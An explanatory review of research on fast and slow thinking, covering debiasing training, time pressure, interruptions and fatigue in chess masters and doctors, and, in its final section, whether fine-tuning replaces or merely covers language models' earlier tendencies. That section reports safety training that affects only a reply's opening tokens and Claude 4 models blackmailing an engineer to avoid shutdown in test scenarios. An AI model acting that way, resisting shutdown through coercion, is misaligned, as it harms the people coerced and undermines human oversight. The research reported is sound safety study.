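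One likely difficulty is that no simple feature of such an argument reveals the right answer. In a base-rate problem, people can look for the bigger group, but here they have to work out how the statements fit together. Even untrained people seem less consistent in their fast answers to these arguments. Voudouri, Bago and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow*, measured how consistently each person was right or wrong on conflict items of the same type. Average consistency was 96 percent for bat-and-ball problems and 93 percent for base-rate problems, but 81 percent for these arguments.

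### Why a short explanation can be enough

A five-minute explanation is too short to teach anyone probability from scratch. Boissin and her colleagues infer that participants already had the knowledge they needed and that the explanation showed them it was relevant. In the base-rate experiment, 30 percent of the trained group were already solving the conflict items before any explanation, mostly with their first answer.

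Results like these have led some psychologists to revise the dual-process account to say that a problem can bring two intuitive responses to mind, one from a stereotype and the other from elementary logic or mathematics that school has made nearly effortless. The stronger one becomes the first answer. Training would then work by strengthening the logical intuition, and people would need to deliberate only when the wrong intuition was stronger. De Neys set out his views on the theory in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), published with other researchers' commentaries. The account fits the training results, but Boissin and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say that a theory with only one kind of process would fit equally well.

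The revised account is more convincing because people can also give correct first answers against a much stronger habit, reading. In the Stroop task, participants see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the blue ink. Voudouri and colleagues gave people three quarters of a second to answer while remembering six digits. Their first answers were right on 67 percent of conflict items, where guessing would give 25 percent, and on 83 percent of items where the word and the ink matched. When people's final answer to a conflict item was right, their first answer had also been right 71 percent of the time.

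A second experiment used the Flanker task, in which people report the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five. On conflict items, the other arrows point the opposite way. With a deadline of 0.42 seconds, people's first answers were right on 67 percent of conflict items and 83 percent of the others. When the final answer to a conflict item was correct, the first answer had also been correct 69 percent of the time.

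These percentages leave out more than 40 percent of the trials, mostly because people missed the deadline. When the researchers included these trials and counted every late first answer as wrong, the 71 and 69 percent fell to 47 and 43 percent. Many correct final answers still followed a correct first answer, but most did not.

In both tasks, load also reduced accuracy more on conflict items than on the others. People can therefore often give the right answer first while an older habit competes with it, and a larger drop on conflict items does not mean that people reached every correct answer by correcting a wrong one.

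More recent work applies the procedure to errors of memory and attention. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two without noticing that it was Noah's ark. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler (2025) concludes from three experiments with such questions that psychologists need to revise the view that people avoid the error only by deliberately correcting an intuitive answer.

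### Does the deadline prevent deliberation?

All this evidence depends on the fast stage preventing deliberation. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, found that time pressure hinders deliberation on that test, while making people wait encourages it. But hindering deliberation may not prevent it entirely.

The three-second deadline in the base-rate experiment was much less severe than the deadlines in the Stroop and Flanker tasks, since participants missed it on only 3.5 percent of trials. In the bat-and-ball experiments, people had eight seconds to give their fast answer and took a little over four on average. That may have been enough time for trained participants to deliberate. People typically need more than 30 seconds to solve the problem correctly without a time limit, but that figure comes from people who had to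 discover the method themselves. Someone who has just read three worked examples could subtract and halve much faster.

Training might have made deliberation fast enough to finish before the deadline, without changing what comes to mind first. The memory task should make deliberating harder, but remembering four crosses may still leave enough working memory for a short calculation.

Researchers could test whether trained people are calculating quickly or whether the right answer has become their first response by tightening the deadline or lengthening the memory task in stages. If they are calculating quickly, their accuracy on conflict items should collapse at some point while accuracy on equally difficult control items holds up. Otherwise, accuracy on both should fall together. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know whether training will hold up under a particular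 load. Trained answers mostly held up under the load tested, but this doesn't show that they would hold up under more.

Deliberation during training helps people learn, but they can learn something even with little of it. In *Examining the role of deliberation in de-bias training*, Boissin, Caparos and De Neys (2024) put people under time pressure and gave them a second task while they studied the explanation of the bat-and-ball problem. The more freely people could think, the more they improved, but even the most constrained group improved significantly, and the effect lasted two months.

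### Puzzles and lifelong beliefs

Somebody who learns to answer "businessman" does not have to give up any belief. They can still think firemen are braver than businessmen, and learn only that another fact matters more in this problem. A child who learns that the sun is not alive, by contrast, has to stop believing that it is. The training experiments may therefore show how easily people can change which of two acceptable considerations they use first, which is a smaller achievement than replacing a false belief.

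Shtulman and Young gave undergraduates a science tutorial about as short as the puzzle training, but it made them no faster than practice alone did. Even after years of study, scientists still hesitate over counterintuitive statements. However, these experiments mostly measured how long people took to answer, while the puzzle experiments measured whether their first answer was right. Trained puzzle-solvers might also hesitate slightly before answering "businessman", and scientists' first answers might be right on most statements despite the hesitation.

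Using the same procedure for both would make the comparison fairer. Schoenmakers and De Neys (2026), in *From Knowledge to Intuition*, presented a project of this kind in Barcelona in May 2026. They are using the two-response procedure with counterintuitive science statements and examining whether it matters how early in life people learn a concept. Their abstract gives no results. If adults' first answers are mostly right for concepts they learned early and wrong for those they learned late, time and practice would be a likely reason.

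Boissin and her colleagues also caution that training may be less effective on beliefs that people care about, such as stereotypes that affect hiring or convictions about vaccines and climate change, than on the mild associations in their puzzles.

### What longer practice adds

An explanation can strengthen knowledge that people already have, but new skills need practice before they become automatic, meaning fast and nearly effortless. In the classic experiments reported in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) had people search for particular characters in brief displays. When the same characters were always targets, practice made the search quick and largely unaffected by how many characters people had to check. Practice helped much less when a character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next.

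After long practice, the experimenters also reversed the roles of the letters, so that people had to search for the ones they had learned to ignore. People did worse than at the very start of training and needed a great deal more practice to recover, because the habit that had made the task easy now interfered with it. A student is in a similar position when years of everyday experience have taught them the wrong answer.

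Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explains how practice could change the first answer. A beginner works out each answer step by step, and each time stores a memory of the problem and its answer. When the problem comes up again, working out the answer and remembering it run in parallel, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. As memories accumulate, it becomes more likely that one of them will supply the answer first. If each memory has a 5 percent chance of coming to mind within a second, the chance that at least one of 50 independent memories will do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

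On this theory, practice makes an answer robust under load because remembering it takes fewer steps than working it out. Practice should help mainly with problems like those a person has already solved, and the short training has the same limit. Since new memories do not have to erase old ones, a long-practised wrong answer could still sometimes come to mind first.

Practice can also lead people to answer quickly but wrongly. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied intuition in skilled workers such as firefighters, reached agreement on when to trust experts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition when the situation contains regular cues to the right answer and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these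 conditions hold.

Feedback has to show people what to change. On the bat-and-ball problem, Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) found that most participants stayed biased after only repetition or minimal feedback. An explanation works better because it identifies the tempting answer and shows why it is wrong.

The base-rate experiments suited learning unusually well because the bigger group was always the right answer. Outside the laboratory, the stereotype is often a reasonable guide, and people may never find out when it misled them. A radiologist who soon learns what the surgeon found is more likely to develop reliable first answers than an emergency doctor who sends patients home and rarely hears what happened to them.

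## How do time pressure, second tasks and fatigue affect skilled professionals?

Severe time pressure clearly makes experts perform worse. Interruptions have done less damage in experiments than most people would expect, and the best-known theory of mental fatigue has failed two large tests. Researchers have used tournament games, written medical cases and hospital records to test whether years of practice on similar problems protect chess masters and doctors when time or attention is short. Practice could protect them if it makes the right answer come to mind first.

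Few of these studies include both conflict items and matched control items, so they mainly show how far performance falls under load, and only occasionally whether an older tendency has come back.

### Chess masters in fast games

Researchers can measure performance unusually precisely in chess because players work against a clock and computer programs can judge every move. The Elo system also rates all players on one scale, with beginners below 1000 and grandmasters usually above 2500.

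Chess masters may play well because they recognise many familiar arrangements of pieces, which bring promising moves to mind, and because they search ahead by imagining moves and replies. Recognition is much faster than search, so a master who relies mainly on recognition should play almost as well in a fast game as in a slow one.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. His results corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with his usual 2750. Gobet and Simon considered this drop small and took it as evidence that he relied on recognition. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, recount critics' reply that the drop would have moved the best player in the world to about sixtieth place. Under the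 Elo formula, a player rated 104 points above an opponent should win about 65 percent of the points between them.

Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to count blunders in games between the same top grandmasters at two speeds, about three minutes a move and less than 30 seconds a move. A blunder was generally a move that the program rated at least one and a half pawns worse than its own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones.

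Chabris and Hearst thought this increase in blunders was substantial and concluded that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had believed. Gobet pointed out in his reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, that thinking time had fallen more than sixfold while blunders had risen by only 36.5 percent. He argued that masters' play should have suffered more if they depended mainly on search. He added that nobody could call the increase large or small without knowing how much time pressure harms the play of weaker players or what each theory predicts.

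The same tournament included blindfold games, in which players keep the whole position in their heads. These games were about as fast as the rapid ones, so they added a memory load to the time pressure. Players made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves, which was not reliably more than in the rapid games. However, Gobet warns that players may have chosen safer moves when they could not see the board. In the 2002 to 2007 editions of the tournament, the difference between blindfold and rapid games was substantial.

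Vidulich and Tsang studied a much larger cut in thinking time, comparing 104 pairs of games from 1998 and 1999. The same 20 grandmasters played the same opponents at about three minutes a move and at about 7.5 seconds a move. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each move was than the best available move.

| Measure | 3 minutes a move | 7.5 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| Moves for which the program found a better one | 20% | 27% |
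| Average size of those errors | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss per move, over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in the fast games, and the effect on average loss per move was very large (d = 1.30). In the slow games, losers gave away 0.24 pawns more per move than winners, so the extra 0.18 pawns per move that these players gave away in the fast games could easily decide a game.

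Still, the program could not improve on 73 percent of the moves the grandmasters played with a twenty-fourth of the usual time. Recognition probably supplies a good move in most positions, while search prevents mistakes in the others. An experiment by Moxley and colleagues, which Vidulich and Tsang describe, supports this. Players thought aloud about chess positions for five minutes each. In easy positions, the stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned in 73 percent of cases, and the weaker players did so in 50 percent. In difficult positions, both groups usually changed their minds, and the stronger players kept their first move only 22 percent of the time.

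Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship chess matches, in which players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones, because players moved quickly when the choice was easy. This reversed in the last five moves before the deadline, when errors on fast moves rose sharply. After the deadline, players had more time, slowed down and made fewer errors.

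Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found the same contrast in more than 215,000 moves by professionals. In slow games, each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a chance of playing the best one that was 2.3 percentage points lower, probably because players spent longer on positions they found hard. But among moves that took equally long in similarly complex positions, having an extra half hour left on the clock was associated with a chance about 2.4 points higher. Measuring load by how quickly people answer will therefore confuse easy problems with time pressure.

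These studies do not show whether hurried masters return to beginners' habits or just overlook things. Sunde and colleagues used Maia, a chess program that predicts human moves from patterns without searching ahead. Researchers could use a similar program to find conflict items, which in chess are positions where the natural-looking move is wrong, and then test whether time pressure makes masters choose that move in particular.

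### Doctors under time pressure

Experiments on doctors have given conflicting results. In most of them, residents (doctors in specialist training) read cases on a computer and type a diagnosis. The table lists the main experiments, with scores out of 100.

| Study | Doctors | Time per case, hurried and unhurried | Score, hurried and unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | 204 residents | 69 and 89 s | 44.5 and 45.0 |
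| Monteiro and colleagues | 152 residents, 46 emergency physicians | 55 and 73 s | No reliable difference |
| Alqahtani, first experiment | 37 residents | About the same | 80 and 81 (simple cases), 25 and 26 (complex cases) |
| Alqahtani, second experiment | 42 residents | 96 and 152 s | 33 and 51 |
| Alqahtani and colleagues | 75 residents | 86 and 182 s | 44 and 53 |

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) told one group of residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes and another to be careful and thorough, and found no difference in accuracy. The two groups came from successive years, so they were not assigned at random. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) assigned doctors at random and also found that instructions to hurry made no difference to accuracy.

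Alqahtani's doctoral thesis on time pressure in medicine reports experiments that used false feedback. After each case, a display told residents in the hurried group that they were falling behind schedule, however fast they had worked. In the first experiment this did not make them work faster, so it could not test the effect of haste. In the second, stronger messages cut the time per case by 37 percent, and scores fell by 18 points. This is a large effect (d of about 0.85), but it comes from only 42 people. A larger experiment by Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018), in *Factors underlying suboptimal diagnostic performance in physicians under time pressure*, cut the time by more than half, and scores fell by 9 points.

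The severity of the pressure probably explains much of the disagreement. Norman, Monteiro and their colleagues cut the time per case by only about a quarter, and doctors may have had that much to spare. But severity can't explain all of it, because the deepest cut in time did not produce the largest fall in accuracy.

Alqahtani suggests that the difficulty of the cases matters too, since extra time does not help a doctor who lacks the necessary knowledge. Norman's residents got only 45 percent of their cases right even when they worked slowly. But Alqahtani's unhurried residents got only 51 percent right in the second experiment, so their cases were not much easier. Monteiro's emergency physicians got 71 percent right, which left plenty of room for a decline, and speed did not lower their accuracy either.

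Experience may have protected those physicians. Among the more experienced half of Alqahtani's 42 residents, time pressure had no reliable effect on accuracy. But that analysis covered only about 20 people, and Alqahtani chose it after seeing the results, so it only weakly supports the idea.

Hurried doctors may make mistakes because they think of fewer possibilities. In the 2018 experiment, doctors under time pressure reported more stress and came up with fewer plausible alternatives per case (0.37 compared with 0.51). Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that stress and the shortage of alternatives cause the errors. In their summary of the analysis, they report reliable links from time pressure to stress and to the number of alternatives, but none from either of these to accuracy, so this explanation remains tentative.

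A doctor may fail to think of a disease without having gone back to an old intuition, so to test for that, researchers need to know in advance which wrong answer will tempt people. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) tried to set up such an error by exposing 117 residents to certain diagnoses, then giving them similar-looking cases with a different correct answer. The earlier diagnoses had no significant effect on the residents' answers, so the researchers could not study how speed affects that kind of error. Residents did reach correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones, as Norman and colleagues had also found, but this would be expected if hard cases take longer.

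Time pressure does more obvious harm when people have to look for information. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a medical search engine. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure, 19.6 under medium pressure and 10.3 under high pressure. A written case puts all the facts on the screen, but a hurried doctor on a ward may also skip the question or test that would have revealed the answer.

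### Interruptions

Emergency physicians face about ten interruptions an hour, according to Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. In Monteiro's experiment, interruptions added about eight seconds to each case but did not affect accuracy. Alajaji and her colleagues then ran three experiments with residents in Saudi Arabia, and none showed a loss of accuracy.

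Three experiments tested how interruptions affect medical residents' diagnoses. In the first, 42 residents diagnosed eight cases. Half of them had to stop partway through every other case to solve a word puzzle, and could then reread the whole case. In the second, with 78 residents, the interruptions resembled real requests from colleagues, and residents could not go back to the first part of the case. Interrupted residents averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the others averaged 0.94. The third experiment, with 30 residents, added time pressure, and the interrupted group did slightly better.

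These experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect. An experiment with 78 people split evenly into two groups has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.64 standard deviations or larger. That would be a large loss of accuracy from a few interruptions, and a loss half that size would still matter to patients.

An interruption is a different kind of load from a concurrent task. Someone who remembers a dot pattern while solving a puzzle does both at once, whereas an interrupted doctor switches to another task and then has to return to the first. The main danger may be that the doctor never does. AHRQ describes a study of 18 emergency department staff who resumed only 87 percent of their interrupted clinical tasks. Experiments that put the case back on the screen after an interruption prevent this failure.

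AHRQ also cites evidence that radiology residents were 12 percent more likely to make a diagnostic error when they received one phone call more than average. But residents may get more calls during busy shifts, when they also have more scans to read. AHRQ notes that surprisingly little research has tested whether heavy cognitive load causes diagnostic errors.

### Choking under pressure

Psychologists call it choking when skilled people perform worse than usual because the result matters to them. Pressure may cause worry that takes up working memory, as a second task would, or it may make people monitor movements they normally make without attention. Beilock and Carr found evidence for both explanations, in different kinds of skill.

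*On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (2001) reports an experiment in which people practised golf putting. One group practised normally, another practised while listening for a particular word, and a third practised while being filmed. When the experimenters later raised the stakes, the first two groups putted worse, but the group used to being filmed did not. This suggests that pressure harms putting by making people self-conscious rather than by distracting them.

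Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, compared the effects of doing a second task with those of attending to one's own movements. Experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a tone than while paying attention to their swing. Experienced footballers likewise dribbled better with their right foot when they listened for a word than when they monitored the foot. With their less practised left foot, they did better when they monitored it. Attending to a skill can therefore help or harm the same person's performance, depending on how well they have learned that skill.

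The pattern is different in mental arithmetic. In *When High-Powered People Fail* (2005), Beilock and Carr found that pressure lowered accuracy on demanding problems only among people with a large working memory, who normally did best. Pressure apparently took away the capacity that gave them their advantage. Their earlier study with Kulp and Holt, *More on the Fragility of Performance* (2004), found that pressure no longer harmed performance on problems people had practised so often that they could remember the answers. This fits the idea that remembering an answer needs less working memory than calculating it.

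Distraction should therefore cause more errors when people have to work out a trained answer, and self-monitoring should cause more when they no longer need to. Diagnosis probably involves both recognition and calculation, so findings from golf and arithmetic each apply to it only in part.

### When a second task helps

Load can even make people more rational, if the mistake itself takes attention. In *Better generalization through distraction?*, Dome and Wills (2025) studied a mistake called the inverse base-rate effect. The Psychonomic Society's *Don’t think too much … it might make you irrational* describes the effect. People learn to diagnose invented diseases from pairs of symptoms. Symptoms A and B indicate a common disease, and A and C indicate one that is a third as common. The experimenter then shows B and C together. B has appeared only with the common disease and C only with the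 rare one, so the common disease is the better guess, but people tend to choose the rare one.

One explanation is that people first learn to connect A with the common disease, which leads them to misdiagnose the rare one. To avoid repeating the mistake, they start paying special attention to C. When they later see B and C together, C has too much influence. If so, anything that disrupts these shifts of attention should reduce the effect.

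Dome and Wills studied the inverse base-rate effect, in which people choose a rare disease too often. They had half their participants remember six spoken digits on each trial. In the first experiment, participants without the digit task showed the effect, while the evidence for those with it was inconclusive. The second experiment added a five-second time limit for everyone. Participants with only the time limit still showed the effect, but there was strong evidence that those who also had to remember digits did not.

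People did the digit task during learning as well as testing, so it may have stopped them from acquiring the bias. Distracting people only after they had learned the symptoms normally might not reduce the bias, because it could already have become a habit.

*An indirect debiasing method* reports the more familiar effect of load on a different judgement. A prompt helped some people use a base rate of 17.6 percent when they estimated how likely something was. Among those who saw the prompt, 25 percent gave exactly that figure under low load and 4 percent did under high load. These are about seven people and one person, so the difference is weak evidence. But load would plausibly weaken a correction that takes effort to apply, just as it can weaken a bias that takes effort to acquire.

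### Stress and habits

Stress can change what people do as well as how well they do it. In *Stress Prompts Habit Behavior in Humans*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) had some people hold a hand in ice water while being filmed, and others hold a hand in warm water. Everyone then learned to make two choices, each of which usually produced a different food or drink. They then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it, and continued with the task.

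Participants who had not been stressed mostly stopped making the choice that led to the unwanted food, while stressed participants kept making it. Schwabe and Wolf interpret this as a shift from goal-directed action, which depends on what a person currently wants, to habit, which continues even when the person no longer wants the outcome. Because the stress came before the learning, it might have changed what people learned. In a 2010 study, Schwabe and Wolf applied the stress after the learning and again found more habitual responding.

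This resembles a failure of override, because an older response replaces one that fits the present situation. However, the habit was less than an hour old and the stakes were trivial. Such habits are also hard to create on purpose. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce them through extra practice. We may therefore learn little from the task about a surgeon's or pilot's habits, which have taken years to form.

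### The theory of ego depletion

Psychologists once thought they had more evidence about fatigue than about any other kind of load. In the 1990s, Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply of mental energy, so resisting one temptation leaves people with less energy to resist the next. They called this ego depletion. If they were right, people should fail to override their intuitive responses more often after any long period of effort.

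Researchers typically gave people two unrelated tasks in a row, expecting those whose first task demanded self-control to do worse on the second. In 2010, Hagger and colleagues combined 198 such tests and found a moderately large average effect (d = 0.62). But this average may be inflated, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures and researchers could choose among many ways of measuring the result.

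Hagger and colleagues (2016) then organised a replication with 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories, all following the same preregistered plan. The average effect was 0.04, and its confidence interval included zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the first task, pressing a key for some words containing the letter "e" but not others, was too easy to tire anyone. Vohs and colleagues (2021) consulted experts on the effect to choose better procedures and ran them with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. The effect was 0.06, again not statistically significant.

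When Vohs and colleagues included the participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and only just reliable. A very small effect may therefore exist, but it would matter little in practice and is far too small for a typical laboratory experiment to detect.

These results concern a few minutes of effort. Losing a night's sleep has much clearer effects, but not the ones ego depletion theory predicts. Lim and Dinges (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables*, found that sleep loss greatly increased lapses in simple tasks that demand constant attention, but its average effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small and not reliable.

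### Fatigue over a working day

A whole day of difficult decisions might still affect how people decide, even though a few minutes of laboratory work does not. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) describes decision fatigue as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less effort. For a family doctor, that may mean prescribing an antibiotic instead of explaining to a patient why it would not help.

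Many records of real decisions seem to show that professionals decide differently as they tire. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises several of the best-known findings. Israeli parole boards were more likely to decide in prisoners' favour early in the day and again after lunch. Primary care doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain toward the end of the day, and more antibiotics as a shift went on. In the antibiotic study, *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (2014), Linder and colleagues found that the odds of a prescription for a respiratory infection were about 26 percent higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first.

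Other things besides fatigue change over a day. Patients who come late may be sicker, or may have waited until after work because they felt sure they needed treatment. A doctor who is running behind may write a prescription to save time without being tired. Parole boards may hear different kinds of case before and after a break. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which became less accurate when financial analysts issued many in one day. But even a sample that large can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effects of whatever made the day or hour busy.

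In *When Fatigue Turns Deadly*, Ma, Correll and colleagues (2013) reported an association between fatigue and racial bias in police recruits' decisions to shoot in a computer simulation. The error is specific, since a stereotype competes with what the recruit sees. But the researchers did not assign recruits to be tired, so the tired recruits may have differed from the rest in other ways, and a simulation lacks the danger of a real encounter.

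The best test so far comes from a Swedish telephone service where nurses advise callers and rate how urgently they need care. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, obtained records of 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses. They registered their analysis before they had access to the data. If tired nurses avoid effort, we would expect them to rate calls as more urgent, to be safe, and to give their usual rating for that type of complaint more often.

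The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 percent at six in the evening and 21.1 percent at midnight. Fatigue could explain the rise, but midnight callers may well be sicker than morning callers. To separate the two explanations, Andersson and his colleagues looked at weekday afternoons, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and the system gives both groups calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked for about 6.5 hours and taken 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about 40 minutes and taken four.

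In 9,648 calls from this period, the two groups gave almost the same ratings. The morning nurses' ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a credible interval from about zero to 0.10. The morning nurses also had 7 percent higher odds of giving their usual rating, but this result was compatible with no difference too. A second comparison, of calls before and after a break, showed small differences in the opposite direction to that expected from fatigue.

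Andersson and colleagues report that their results are more than 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has the predicted effect. This figure exaggerates the evidence for no effect at all, because their calculation assumed that an effect could be as large as the entire rating scale. Any small difference would therefore have counted as evidence for no effect. If they had expected only small effects, the result for urgency in the overlap period would have been about equally likely with or without an effect. The credible interval is a better guide, and it indicates that an effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

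The study has other limits. Andersson and colleagues recorded how nurses rated calls but did not check whether the ratings were right, and the nurses had a computer system that guided them through each caller's symptoms. The study also covered only ordinary shifts, which are much less tiring than a night without sleep. Even so, it is far more convincing than studies that only follow decisions over the day, because it compares tired and fresh nurses at the same hour with similar callers.

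### Which skills does load threaten?

The evidence of harm is strongest for severe time pressure on tasks that require people to search, such as looking ahead in chess or looking up the answer to a medical question. Mild pressure on a doctor who already has all the facts may do no measurable harm. Second tasks and worry are more likely to impair calculation than well-practised movement, and nobody has shown convincingly that short interruptions make diagnoses less accurate. The evidence that an ordinary day's work weakens professional judgement is poor, although lack of sleep does make people less attentive.

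Duration is therefore a bad measure of load. Grandmasters with seven seconds to choose a move lose time they need, while nurses at the end of a shift may still have everything they need for the next call. Duration matters less than how much of the answer a person still has to work out, and whether the load takes away the time or working memory to do so.

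## Does fine-tuning replace a model's earlier tendencies or cover them?

Scientists still hesitate over statements about whether the sun is alive, even though they know it is not, so training can leave a person's older idea in place. Researchers can study whether this happens more directly in a language model, because they can record and alter its internal workings before and after fine-tuning. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 suggested that fine-tuning mostly covers earlier tendencies, and later work shows that some training does more than cover them. None of these experiments compared conflict items with control items under load.

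### How a small change can hide a capability

During fine-tuning, an algorithm compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts the weights (the model's numerical settings) slightly to reduce the error. Once the output is right, there is almost no error left to correct. No step in this procedure is designed to delete an older computation that no longer affects the answer.

Suppose a model can count the a's in a string of letters, and it is then fine-tuned to count the b's in strings that always contain one more b than a. The smallest change is to keep its old function f, which counts the a's, and add a function g that adds one to the result. The model then answers every training example correctly, but f is intact, so anything that disables g will make the model output the number of a's again.

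Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, set up this situation in a small artificial network that could count a's and was fine-tuned to count b's. When the network had rarely counted b's before fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the network's basic units, restored its ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. They call a small, localised change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper".

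The researchers also tested models that write simple children's stories. They trained these models to include plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them to stop. One fine-tuned model put twists in 12 percent of its stories, the same share as a control model whose training stories had contained none. When the researchers then trained both models to write twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56 percent after 30 training steps and the control model reached 31 percent. The fine-tuned model had kept much of its earlier ability to write twists.

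These experiments show that fine-tuning can hide a capability, but they don't show how often this happens in large models. The networks were tiny, and Jain and colleagues had built a shortcut into the counting data. When they removed the shortcut and changed the weights in larger steps, fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation in one of their test networks.

### Refusals that depend on the opening words

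A model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked how far into a reply safety training affects what a model writes. They compared the pre-trained models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the versions their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained versions opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" about 96 percent of the time.

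Qi and colleagues then started the pre-trained models' replies with refusal phrases. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent for Gemma. The pre-trained models already tended to keep refusing once a reply began with a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing how replies begin.

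To see whether it had, they measured how much the two versions of each model differed at every position in a harmful reply, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This multiplies the trained version's probability for each possible next token by the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions' probabilities, then sums the results. If the trained version would refuse with probability 0.96 and the pre-trained one with probability 0.10, the divergence is about 2.0. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, it is only 0.02. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful reply was under way, the trained version continued it much as the pre-trained one would have.

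A plausible reason is that people who write example replies for training rarely write one that starts to comply and then stops, so the model has few examples of changing course. Qi and colleagues added such examples and found that the effect of training reached further into the reply.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from training in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. The concentration in the opening words therefore seems to result from these models' training, and developers can reduce it.

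### Returning to pre-training behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert to their pre-training behaviour when trained further, a tendency they call elasticity. In their theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pre-training used 10,000 times as much text as fine-tuning, further training should disturb fine-tuned behaviour roughly 10,000 times as much as pre-training behaviour.

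In one experiment, researchers saved three successive versions of Llama models during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, and the later versions' outputs may have been harder to predict.

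Their other main experiment is more convincing. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better but ended up worse. Their higher starting point could explain a larger drop, but not why they finished lower. Performance initially fell faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

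This drift suggests only that the earlier behaviour remains easy to recover. It happened during further training, whereas a model's weights normally stay the same while people use it, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a model to return to that behaviour over a long conversation.

Researchers call fine-tuning shallow when it changes few neurons, when it affects only the first few tokens, or when a little more training undoes it. None of these makes a disposition fragile under load. For example, a wrapper of 15 neurons could still work well in a long or distracting context if nothing in that context interferes with those neurons.

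### Does newer training go deeper?

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in these scenarios they acted on their own and used software tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training, probably including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story.

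Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This fits a theory by Marks and colleagues, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises, that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The other characters may still be available when a situation does not clearly call for the Assistant.

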